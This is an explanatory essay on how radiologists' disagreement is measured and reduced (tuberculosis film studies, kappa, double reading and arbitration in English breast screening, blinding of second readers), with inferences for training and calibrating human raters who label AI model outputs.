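# Lessons from medical image reading for training and calibrating AI feedback raters

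## Reader disagreement and how it is measured

Medical image readers are professionals who look for disease in X-rays, scans, microscope slides and photographs of the eye. They often disagree about the same image, and a reader may judge an image differently on a second look. Researchers have measured this disagreement since the 1940s, and health services have tried to reduce it with second opinions, panels, certification and practice cases with known answers. AI companies now depend on similar judgments from the raters they employ to compare, grade or flag a model's outputs, and these raters also disagree.

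A radiologist in breast screening looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most of the women do not have cancer, the signs of cancer are often faint, and the radiologist may alarm a healthy woman or send a sick one home. A rater at an AI company reads a question and two answers from a model and records which answer is better. Both answers may be long and look competent, and the more polished one may contain a mistake.

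A preference label records which answer a rater prefers. Developers collect these labels in large numbers to train a reward model, which predicts which answers raters would prefer. They then adjust the main model so that its answers score well with the reward model. An oversight label records whether an output or an action breaks a rule or is unsafe. Developers use oversight labels to train automatic filters and to check how a finished model behaves. A quirk that most raters share can pass into the model through their labels. Random disagreement makes each label less informative, so developers need more of them.

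### The chest X-ray studies of the 1940s

Radiologists discovered by accident how much they disagreed. In the 1940s health authorities were X-raying whole populations for tuberculosis, and the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which kind of film worked best. Carl Birkelo and colleagues, including the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy, X-rayed everyone in one of its institutions four times, on 35-mm film, small stereo film, large paper negatives and the full-size celluloid film that hospitals used. Five experts read every set independently. Two to three months later they read the celluloid films again.

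Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, reported that one reader picked 56 of 1,256 celluloid films as suggestive of tuberculosis, while another picked 100 from the same set. They differed this much even though the readers had met several times beforehand to agree on a method and vocabulary, in what a labelling team would now call calibration sessions.

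One reader, whom Yerushalmy calls N, marked 59 celluloid films positive and missed between 24 and 30% of the same people on each of the other, cheaper kinds of film. But on the first reading of the celluloid films, N had also missed 22% of those N called positive on the second, so most of the apparent weakness of the cheaper films was due to N's inconsistency.

Yerushalmy then had to compare the films without knowing who was really positive, because the only way to find out was to use one of the films under comparison. He pooled all 20 readings of each person (five readers, four films) and counted a person as positive if at least 11 of the readings were, which gave 62 people. The celluloid film yielded 250 positive readings out of a possible 310, and each of the other films yielded 259, so the films performed about equally well. Of the 62 people, 21 had lesions so plain that every reader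 marked them on every film. For the other 41, the average chance of a miss was about 28%. A further 171 people had between one and five positive readings. This pooled vote is an early version of a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score readers. Its weakness is that it relies on the same fallible readings it is used to judge.

The San Francisco radiologist Henry Garland addressed the subject in *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949). According to Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, the reports together showed that readers disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. Other accounts give Garland's 30% as the share of positive films that a reader missed, which is a different quantity. An error rate depends heavily on which films are in the denominator. If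 10 of 100 films show disease, and a reader misses three of them and wrongly flags two healthy ones, the reader has erred on 5% of all the films but missed 30% of those that show disease. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* repeats both kinds of figure for radiology in general, with errors in 3 to 5% of everyday readings and in about 30% of the images in retrospective studies.

Many radiologists did not believe the statistics until they had tested themselves. Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands repeated the work and, as Lysen recounts, a group of highly experienced radiologists who read and reread a set of survey films kept finding the same degree of variability. In an editorial published alongside Yerushalmy's article, Francis Weber, who ran the federal tuberculosis control division, passed on a suggestion that at least two people read every survey film independently. Few services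 did so in the 1950s. Lysen attributes this partly to the extra work and partly to professional status, because the obvious affordable second readers were staff without medical degrees and radiologists wanted to keep diagnosis to themselves.

### Missing a feature, misjudging it, or drawing the line elsewhere

Counting disagreements does not explain why readers disagree. One reader may miss a small fracture, or notice a shadow but mistake it for something else. Two readers may also interpret the same shadow in the same way but have different thresholds for whether it is serious enough to report.

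Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, sorted disagreements by cause. Six radiologists, in two separate panels of three, each read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. They disagreed about fractures because some readers missed them, and once a colleague pointed one out, the others nearly always accepted it. They disagreed about edema (fluid in the lungs) because they had different thresholds for reporting it. Everyone could see the hazy patches that radiologists call opacities, but they disagreed on whether a patch meant infection, fluid or something else.

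The source of a disagreement also affected which method of combining readers' opinions improved agreement. Duggan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance and runs from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect agreement). For fractures, alpha was 0.51 between single readers, 0.64 between the majority votes of the two panels, and 0.75 when a panel counted a fracture as present if any member had seen it. The any-member rule did not improve agreement on opacities (0.43, against 0.44 for single readers), but majority voting raised it to 0.62. Edema stayed difficult, with an alpha of 0.23 for single readers, 0.30 for majority votes and 0.44 after the panels had discussed their disagreements. These values measure only agreement, and the X-rays came with no independent proof of which answer was right.

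*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine used eye tracking to study why radiologists missed lung nodules on chest films. If the radiologist's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, the researchers called the miss a failure of search. If the gaze rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, they called it a failure of recognition, and if longer, a failure of decision. About 30% of the misses were failures of search, 25% of recognition and 45% of decision. The 600-millisecond cutoff is a convention, so the split between recognition and decision deserves less weight than the finding that the radiologist's gaze had reached the nodule in roughly 70% of the misses.

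A rater grading a long AI answer could make the same errors. The rater may skip over a false sentence, read it and believe it, or know that it is false but think it too minor to count. We can infer from radiology that the same remedies may also work here, with more raters to catch oversights and a clearer written standard for which errors count.

### Discrimination and threshold

Two quantities describe how well a reader does when the right answers are available. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears:

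sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

It is easy to improve either sensitivity or specificity alone. A reader who recalls every woman for further tests has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%, so her recalls don't help identify who has cancer.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of the evaluation of radar operators, deals with this by separating two things that sensitivity and specificity mix together. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, credits the radiologist Lee Lusted with bringing the method into medicine in the 1960s as a result of the tuberculosis film studies. Lysen notes that Lusted had been a volunteer reader in one of Garland and Yerushalmy's experiments.

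In signal detection theory, each image produces some amount of suspicion in the reader. Diseased cases produce more on average, but the distributions for diseased and healthy cases overlap. Discrimination is how far apart the distributions are, and it reflects the reader's skill and the quality of the image. The threshold is the amount of suspicion at which the reader decides to flag an image. Lowering it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity but leaves discrimination unchanged. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve measures discrimination, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1.0 perfect.

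*Saving Women's Lives* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2005) gives an example in which two readers interpret the same 100 mammograms, 10 of which show cancer. One reader finds 8 of the cancers and clears 72 of the 90 healthy women, so sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The other reader wants more evidence before calling an image abnormal, and finds 6 cancers and clears 85 healthy women, for a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94%. (The book misprints the 60% as 70%.) If a reader's levels of suspicion for women with and without cancer form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their peaks, written d′, can be calculated from sensitivity and specificity. It is about 1.7 standard deviations for the first reader and 1.8 for the stricter one. With only ten cancers, that difference is too small to be meaningful, since finding one fewer would lower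 the stricter reader's d′ to 1.6. The two readers are about equally skilled but use different thresholds for calling an image abnormal.

*Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (Barlow, Chi and colleagues, 2004) linked 469,512 mammograms read by 124 American radiologists to later cancer records. Radiologists who read more than 2,000 mammograms a year had 1.89 times the odds of catching a cancer that colleagues who read 1,000 or fewer had, but only 0.76 times the odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman. Radiologists with more years of experience were less likely to catch a cancer and more likely to clear a healthy woman. High-volume radiologists recalled women more readily and experienced ones less readily, but neither volume nor experience was associated with accuracy once the researchers used ROC analysis to account for these different thresholds.

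But radiologists also differ in skill. *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (*OBG Management*, 2008) summarizes a study of 123 radiologists who read mammograms of women with a sign or symptom of breast cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, and it varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates, which a difference in threshold cannot explain. The extremes are probably due in part to small samples, since the average radiologist contributed only about 290 mammograms.

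Experts may also need to readjust when their cases change. Krupinski describes radiologists who move to Arizona, where a fungal infection called Valley Fever leaves white spots on the lungs that look like cancer. At first they call nearly everything cancer, but they learn to tell the two apart after seeing more cases.

For AI raters, the distinction between threshold and ability suggests that a high flagging rate is poor evidence of care. A rater who flags 20% of outputs may be no better at spotting unsafe ones than a rater who flags 5%. If the two differ only in threshold, a clearer rule about when to flag could bring their ratings closer together, but it would do little for a rater who cannot tell safe outputs from unsafe ones.

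### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes three kinds of unwanted variation in judgment that apply to both fields. Level noise is a difference in overall strictness, as when one rater fails more answers than another. Pattern noise is a difference that depends on the case, as when one radiologist worries about calcium specks and another about lopsided tissue, although both recall the same number of women. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments from day to day.

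A good part of what looks like level noise, or differences in strictness, can come from differences among patients. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* summarizes research in which the false-positive rates of American community radiologists ran from 2.6 to 15.9%. After the researchers adjusted for differences among the patients, the radiologists and the testing, the range shrank to 3.5 to 7.9%. Similarly, a rater may look strict because their queue happens to hold worse answers. Reader N's 22% is occasion noise. Measuring occasion noise requires giving a person the same case twice, as Birkelo's team did. If each rater sees a case only once, it can't be distinguished from pattern noise.

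In *Gains in Accuracy from Replicated Readings of Diagnostic Images*, Metz and Shen (1992) used a similar split in a signal detection model, dividing the variation in a reader's suspicion into differences among cases, among readers and among repeated readings by one reader. The last two widen the distributions of suspicion for normal and abnormal cases, so the distributions overlap more and readers distinguish the two kinds of case less accurately.

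Researchers have begun to apply these terms to AI data. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found enough noise in the human labels of two AI test sets to shift the measured performance of people and of ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question met a criterion in a written rubric. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The researchers attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise.

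That last conclusion is too strong because their model has no term for the answer itself, so the remainder also includes real differences in answer quality. Two physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a rough estimate that noise of all kinds makes up closer to 60% of the variance. Level noise is a small part of it by either estimate. If other rating projects are similar, finding and correcting the harsh graders would remove little of the disagreement.

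### Percent agreement, kappa and rare events

The largest recent study of how to measure agreement comes from the English breast screening programme. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, used data from an earlier trial on 401,682 women, each of whose mammograms two readers had judged without knowing the other's decision. These are the counts for the 86,287 women who came for their first screen:

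| | Second reader: recall | Second reader: no recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: recall | 5,179 | 3,076 | 8,255 |
| First reader: no recall | 2,466 | 75,566 | 78,032 |
| Total | 7,645 | 78,642 | 86,287 |

Percent agreement is the share of women on whom the readers made the same decision: (5,179 + 75,566) / 86,287, or 93.6%. That sounds excellent, but most of it comes from healthy women whom almost any reader would clear. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

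kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first reader recalled 9.6% of the women and the second 8.9%. Two people recalling women at random at those rates would agree on about 83% of cases, nearly always on not recalling the woman. The readers agreed on 93.6%, so kappa is (0.936 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833), or 0.62. Prevalence-adjusted kappa sets chance agreement at one half whatever the recall rate, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus one, or 0.87. On a popular verbal scale, the same decisions therefore count as "substantial" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by prevalence-adjusted kappa.

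At least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 women, and both wanted to recall 5,179 of them, or 48%.

Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common the flagged event is. Suppose two readers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% and make their mistakes independently. If half of the cases are diseased, they agree on 79% of cases and kappa is 0.58. If only 1% are diseased, they agree on 90% of cases but kappa drops to 0.10, even though their skill has not changed. With so few positives, chance alone would produce agreement on 89% of cases, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. A similar effect may explain a result in *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*. Readers agreed on 86% of films about abnormal lung tissue, with a kappa of 0.70, and on 82% about cavities, with a kappa of only 0.31.

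Quinn and colleagues found distortions of this kind between groups of women. The last column below follows from their counts.

| Women | Percent agreement | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | Both readers wanted recall, among women whom either would recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen, all | 93.6% | 0.62 | 0.87 | 48% |
| Later screens, all | 97.2% | 0.62 | 0.94 | 46% |
| First screen, cancer | 89.8% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 84% |
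| First screen, no cancer | 93.6% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 45% |

On later screens the readers had earlier mammograms for comparison and agreed more often, but kappa did not change. Kappa was higher among women with cancer, even though the readers agreed less often. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and recommend percent agreement, prevalence-adjusted kappa or the related Gwet's coefficient.

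Kappas should not be compared across groups with different recall rates, but the proposed replacements also have a blind spot. Prevalence-adjusted kappa is only percent agreement on another scale. Two readers who each flag 3% of cases, and never the same case, agree on 94% of cases and have a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.88. Their ordinary kappa is just below zero, which better reflects the lack of overlap in the cases they flag. When one of the English readers wanted to recall a woman with cancer, the other usually did too (84%), far more often than for women without cancer. Kappa was also higher for the women with cancer. The four counts in the two-by-two table of the readers' decisions are more informative than any single coefficient calculated from them.

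In the English data, percent agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates, and Quinn and colleagues infer that such readers recall different extra women. If readers differed only in strictness, two readers with equally low thresholds would mostly recall the same women, so the result suggests pattern noise as well. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because percent agreement tends to fall whenever readers recall more women, and kappa showed no clear trend.

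For AI raters, the effect of prevalence on kappa matters mainly in oversight labelling. When raters check a sample of ordinary use for unsafe outputs, violations are probably rare, and a kappa of 0.3 may reflect that rarity more than any fault in the raters. A team would learn very little by comparing this figure with the kappa from a set of hand-picked difficult cases. The problem mostly doesn't arise with preference labels. If the two answers appear in random order, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa and its adjusted version are nearly equal.

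### When something can settle the question

Agreement between readers, however it is measured, does not show that they are accurate. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* separates a discrepancy, in which two interpretations differ, from an error, in which an interpretation is wrong by an appropriate reference standard. Quinn and colleagues could tell the two apart because they knew which women turned out to have cancer. Of the women at their first screen, 720 had a cancer found at that screen, 172 before the next one and 387 at the next one. Neither reader had wanted to recall 461 of these 1,279 women. The cancers in those 461 were found only through later illness or screening. Some were presumably invisible or not yet present at the first screen, but the agreement statistics count all 461 cases as successes.

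A biopsy or the course of the disease can often settle a medical reading, but not always. Duggan and colleagues point out that for many chest X-rays the reading is the only available source of truth, and Krupinski notes that researchers then turn to panels of experts. Some AI outputs can also be checked independently, since a program passes or fails its tests and a proof checker can verify a proof. Many ratings can't be checked this way, such as which of two pieces of advice was clearer or whether a borderline request deserved a refusal. In HealthBench, physicians' grades are the reference standard for the automated grader, GPT-4.1, which agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. A mistake shared by the physicians and the grader would therefore raise the grader's score.

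## Two readers and arbitration in English breast screening

Two readers of the same mammogram do not always miss the same cancers, so a second reader can catch some that the first missed, but will also raise false alarms of their own. In the English breast screening programme, two readers judge every woman's mammograms (double reading), and a third reader or a small group settles their disagreements (arbitration). The programme records each reader's decision, so researchers can work out what the second reader adds and whether it matters if that reader sees the first one's decision.

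### From first reading to final decision

The readers are radiologists, breast clinicians and radiographers with advanced training. They read the mammograms of 30 to 50 women in a batch, typically without a break. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) gives the average pace as two women a minute.

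For each woman, the first reader records whether to recall her or return her to routine screening, which means another invitation in three years. The second reader does the same for the same batch. If both clear the woman, she returns to routine screening. If both want to recall her, she usually goes to an assessment clinic for more tests, which may include a biopsy. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration.

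Centres arbitrate in different ways. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) counted 13 English centres where a third reader decided and 33 where a group of two or more did. In the Scottish service studied in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), the arbitrator reviewed both readers' assessments along with the images. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to keep recall rates down. A unit in Gateshead began doing so after national recall targets fell in April 2021 (Morrell, Lowes and colleagues, 2024, *Change of arbitration strategy in an NHS BSP unit*).

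Every reader must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. At two women a minute, that is only about 42 hours of reading, and at English detection rates it includes about 43 women whose cancer the programme finds. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (Cheung, Press and colleagues, 2021) reports minimums elsewhere as low as 480 a year, in the United States. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) also normally required arbitrators to have more than two years' experience in breast screening and to work in the assessment clinics, where they would learn how recalled cases turned out.

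The programme also uses disagreements between readers for training. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* has readers discuss their recall, detection and discrepant-cancer rates at a yearly appraisal. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* suggests that all readers review cancers that only one reader caught, because the signs are often subtle.

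Most of the English evidence comes from a single trial, CO-OPS, which tested whether having the two readers go through a batch in opposite orders would counter fading attention. If both readers use the same order and tire towards the end, they are least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. In both arms, either reader might start from either end, so nobody could tell which arm a batch was in. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculated that they needed 1.1 million women to detect a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women screened. The trial ran at 46 centres between 2012 and 2014. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* notes that reversing the order made no difference, but the trial recorded two decisions for each of more than a million women.

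The English studies below, including Quinn and colleagues' study of agreement between readers, all draw on that record. Because the studies overlap, matching results should not count as independent confirmation.

### What the second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used a year of CO-OPS data on 805,206 women at 33 centres. The first readers wanted to recall 38,295 women (4.76%), of whom the programme later diagnosed 6,428 with cancer. With the second reader and arbitration, the programme recalled 32,863 women (4.08%) and diagnosed 7,055 cancers. Per 100,000 women, double reading with arbitration therefore found 78 more cancers and recalled 675 fewer women than the first reader alone would have.

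No reader in this study worked alone, so the result for single reading is hypothetical. A reader who knows that no colleague will follow might be more careful, or recall more women to be safe. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* reports that the researchers gave a similar warning. The comparison also slightly favours double reading, because the study does not count a cancer as found by the first reader if the arbitrator overruled that reader's decision to recall the woman. A reader working alone would have recalled her.

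A second reader helps much less with cancers that are hard for every reader to see. In Quinn and colleagues' data, the first readers cleared 3,343 women whose cancer was found at that screen, before the next one, or at the next one. The second readers flagged 418 of these women, or one in eight, though many of the other women's cancers were probably not visible at the time.

The gain also depends on who reads second. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed eight Dutch radiologists who double-read 106,093 mammograms. The second readers found 37 additional cancers, and two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of them.

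The cancers that only the English second readers found were, on average, less advanced than those the first readers flagged. About 30% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22% for the first readers. The invasive cancers averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Yee reports that 15% of them were of the most aggressive grade, compared with 21%.

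One objection is that some of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have made the woman ill. She then has an operation, and perhaps radiotherapy, without benefit, and the programme counts her as a success. The English programme's standards don't settle the matter. They use small tumours as a sign of quality and set an expectation that 55% of the invasive cancers found by screening will measure less than 15 mm. They are also based on the assumption that finding DCIS, especially high-grade DCIS, saves lives, though they state that there is no firm evidence for this.

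Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose testing whether a new reading method finds cancers that matter by checking whether interval cancers (those that come to light between screens) fall by a similar amount. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies and estimated that double reading with consensus or arbitration prevents 48 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms. From seven studies, it estimated that double reading finds 37 more cancers. If both figures are right, most of the extra cancers would have come to light within a couple of years. But the figures come from different studies and have wide margins of error. The fall in interval cancers could be anywhere from 5% to 36%. Some of the second reader's extra cancers are probably overdiagnosed, and nobody has measured how many, though even among the extra cases of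 DCIS, more than half were high-grade.

### Earlier estimates of the benefit

*Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (2008), a pair of meta-analyses by Taylor and Potts, pooled 17 studies that compared double with single reading. Double reading in general raised both detection and recall. In the studies that used arbitration, it raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2 to 15% and lowered the odds of recall by 4 to 8% (95% confidence intervals). The effect on recall varied considerably between studies, so it is probably harder to predict for a new service than the narrow range suggests.

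The European Commission's estimates, shown here per 100,000 mammograms, are less favourable on recall:

| | Single reading | Double reading with consensus or arbitration | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 460 | 497 | Moderate |
| Interval cancers | 220 | 172 | Moderate |
| Women recalled | 6,030 | 6,512 | Low |
| False alarms | 5,540 | 5,983 | Low |

The increases in recall and false alarms are both compatible with no effect. The guideline found no estimates of the effect on deaths from breast cancer, and nearly all of its studies used film, which European services have mostly replaced with digital images. Its panel made only a conditional recommendation for double reading. Ten of the 20 voting members judged the benefits small and nine judged them moderate.

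The guideline also comments that double reading increases recalls when both readers see at least 5,000 mammograms a year. The English readers all met that minimum, but recalls fell. One likely reason for the conflict is that the guideline pools services that settled disagreements very differently. In the Dutch service that Duijm and colleagues studied in 2009, the two radiologists discussed each disagreement, but one could still insist on a recall. This procedure is much closer to recalling whenever either reader asks than to English arbitration.

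### How the rule for combining readings changes the result

With two readings, a service can recall a woman if either reader asks for it, only if both do, or if an arbitrator agrees with the reader who asked. The table shows the results of each rule for the women in Quinn and colleagues' data, whose two readers judged independently. "With cancer" means diagnosed at that screen, before the next one, or at the next one.

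| Rule | Women recalled | With cancer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 20,563 (5.1%) | 3,513 | 17,050 |
| Both readers ask | 12,667 (3.2%) | 3,251 | 9,416 |
| Either reader asks | 26,929 (6.7%) | 3,931 | 22,998 |
| Arbitration (the actual outcome) | 15,979 (4.0%) | at least 3,539 | at most 12,440 |

The arbitration figures are limits because the published counts include only the 3,539 cancers diagnosed at that screen. Some other women may have been cleared at the clinic and diagnosed with cancer later.

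Recalling a woman when either reader asks works like lowering a single reader's threshold, and recalling her only when both ask works like raising it. Arbitration is different because it adds new information on the cases where it is most useful. The readers disagreed about 14,262 women, so settling every disagreement took a third opinion on only 3.6% of women. Assuming that every woman both readers wanted to recall was recalled, the arbitrators recalled a little under a quarter of the women the readers disagreed about.

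Disagreement between readers is also a sign of intermediate risk. By the broad definition in the table, 26% of the women both readers wanted to recall had cancer, compared with 5% when only one reader wanted a recall and 0.8% when neither did. A service that keeps only the final decision loses this information.

Public Health England pointed out that arbitration can improve specificity but not sensitivity, because it considers only women whom at least one reader has flagged and so cannot find a cancer that both missed. The second reader finds cancers that the first missed, and the arbitrator removes false alarms from both readers. Together they can find more cancers and recall fewer women than one reader alone.

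Arbitrators also dismiss some real cancers. In the table, recalling every woman whom either reader wanted to recall would bring back at most 392 more women with cancer than arbitration did, but it would take 10,950 more recalls, or at least 28 for each of those women. Some of the 392 had cancers that no test would have found at the time, so the number of extra recalls per cancer found would be higher. By the same broad count, arbitration might have recalled as few as 26 more women with cancer than the first reader alone, although it recalled 4,584 fewer women in all. The fall in false alarms is therefore better established than the size of the gain in detection.

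*Independent Double Reading* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004), an earlier Dutch study of 183 disagreements that had gone to a panel, also found a loss in detection. If the service had recalled all of these women, detection at repeat screens would have risen from 4.4 to 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate from 0.8% to 0.9%.

The choice of rule matters less when readers rarely disagree. In the 2009 Dutch study, discussion between the two radiologists led to 1,448 recalls. Recalling every woman whom either radiologist wanted to recall would have led to 1,473 and found one more cancer. But the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, and although readers tried to decide before looking, this may partly explain their high agreement.

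### Hiding the first reader's decision

English centres can choose whether the second reader sees the first reader's decision. In blinded second reading, the first reader selects blind reporting in the programme's software, and the second reader sees the word "Entered" in place of the decision. The second reader can still find the decision by changing the setting or looking in the paper notes, though there is seldom time for that.

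Cooper and colleagues used data from English breast screening to study what radiologists call alliterative error, in which one reader repeats another's mistake. The data covered 1,119,191 women from 43 centres. Of these centres, 14 blinded the second reader, 23 did not, and 6 did some of each.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
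| Second reader disagreed when the first recalled | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| First reader's recall rate | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader's recall rate | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Recall rate after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with a cancer found | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

Second readers were less likely to disagree with a first reader's request for recall when they could see it. If copying explains the whole difference, it affected about 2,200 of the 39,407 women whom first readers wanted to recall in the unblinded group. An arbitrator would have reviewed these women's cases if the second reader had not known the first decision. Instead, the women went straight to the clinic because the two readers appeared to agree.

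Knowing the first reader's decision influenced the second reader only when the first had asked for a recall. Cooper and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers, centres and women's ages. In this model, when the first reader had cleared a woman at her first screen, the second reader's chance of asking for a recall was 2.3% with or without blinding. One plausible explanation is that clearing a woman is the normal outcome, so a colleague learns little from it, whereas a request for recall draws attention to something specific.

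This also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that second readers at the unblinded centres were more willing to recall women in general. If they had been, they would have recalled more of the women whom the first reader had cleared, and they did not.

It is harder to tell whether blinding improves the programme's results. In the model, blinding was associated with 13% lower odds of recall after arbitration for a woman of average age who had been screened before, and about 8% lower odds for a 60-year-old at her first screen. Cancer detection did not clearly differ. The odds of finding a cancer were 3% higher with blinding, but the 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 3% lower to 9% higher. Sensitivity, calculated from the cancers that appeared within three years, was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without it.

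The centres chose whether to blind the second reader, and those that did may have had better readers or different patients. The first readers' results point to such a difference. First readers decide before there is a second decision to see, yet they also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. The gap was 0.26 percentage points, more than half the gap among second readers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers might instead behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision, or that independent reading might train everyone at a centre to read better.

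To reduce the problem, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres, which used both arrangements. Blinding was again associated with lower odds of recall, by 12% (credible interval 7% to 17%). This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, but it does not replace a randomised trial, because someone still chose which readings to blind. A centre also counted as mixed even if it used one of the arrangements for only 5% of its readings.

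A Dutch comparison came closer to an experiment, because the service alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading. Cooper and colleagues report that sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without it, and that interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screens with blinding. But recall rose from 2.9% to 3.3%, whereas in England it was lower with blinding. This difference makes sense because blinding produces more disagreements, and the Dutch service recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed, while the English one took another look.

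The Dutch researchers then asked a third radiologist to arbitrate the disagreements after the fact. With blinding, this would have reduced recall to 2.2% but also returned sensitivity to 76%, cancelling the gain. The radiologist knew that no woman's care depended on the answer, which may have affected the decisions. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found that a narrower rule, arbitrating only disagreements over low-suspicion findings, would have lowered recall without lowering detection or sensitivity. Under this rule, either reader could still have a woman recalled for a more suspicious finding.

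Experience affects how much second readers defer to their colleagues. De Vries and colleagues examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where second readers start blinded but can choose to see the first reader's decision. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced of the two, and less when the second reader was. Agreement was not associated with recall or cancer detection, but this is weak reassurance because the study had only 11 readers, no data on interval cancers and no record of who had looked. Pairs who agreed more also needed less arbitration, with a kappa of 0.8 corresponding to 36 fewer arbitrated cases per 1,000 than a kappa of 0.4. A service under pressure therefore has a reason to welcome agreement, even when some of it comes from copying.

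Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding wherever a programme arbitrates disagreements. Earlier European guidance also recommended it, but the 2019 guideline recommends it only for research. De Vries and colleagues see a case for letting newly qualified readers see their colleague's decision, to help them learn. A service could get most of the benefit of both approaches by having new readers record their own decision before seeing their colleague's.

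### Second raters who can see the first label

A team that labels AI outputs may have a second rater check the first rater's work. If the second rater opens an item with the first label already filled in and only has to confirm or change it, they are in the same position as an unblinded second reader. The studies above tested readers of mammograms, so applying their findings to AI labelling is an inference.

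If seeing the first rater's label sways the reviewer, their agreement will look better than it would if they worked separately, and fewer doubtful items will reach a third person. For oversight labels, the mammography results suggest that reviewers would tend to accept flags they should have questioned. The risk may be different for preference labels, because neither answer is normally the winner and the first rater's choice could draw the reviewer towards either one. If the Scottish pattern holds, a senior reviewer checking a junior rater may be less easily swayed than a junior checking a senior.

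The first label may also come from a model. De Vries and colleagues cite an experiment in which a wrong opinion from an AI system swayed radiologists at every level of experience, and the least experienced most. A labelling tool that fills in a model's suggested verdict before the rater has read the output could have the same effect.

A labelling team could test for copying more easily than the English programme could, because it can hide the first label at random. It would need about 1,150 flagged items with the label hidden and as many with it visible to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the English one (38.6% against 33.0%) at the 5% significance level. It would need more if a few raters labelled most of the items.

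The same kind of inference applies to the rule for combining two raters' judgments. Where a missed violation would be very harmful, a team might act on either rater's flag and accept the false alarms. For routine violations, it could send disagreements to a third rater. In English screening, fewer than 4% of cases needed a third look. The share would probably be much higher for AI outputs on which raters often disagree, as the physicians in HealthBench did on about 22% of their judgments.

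## Time on task, breaks and rare findings in mammogram reading

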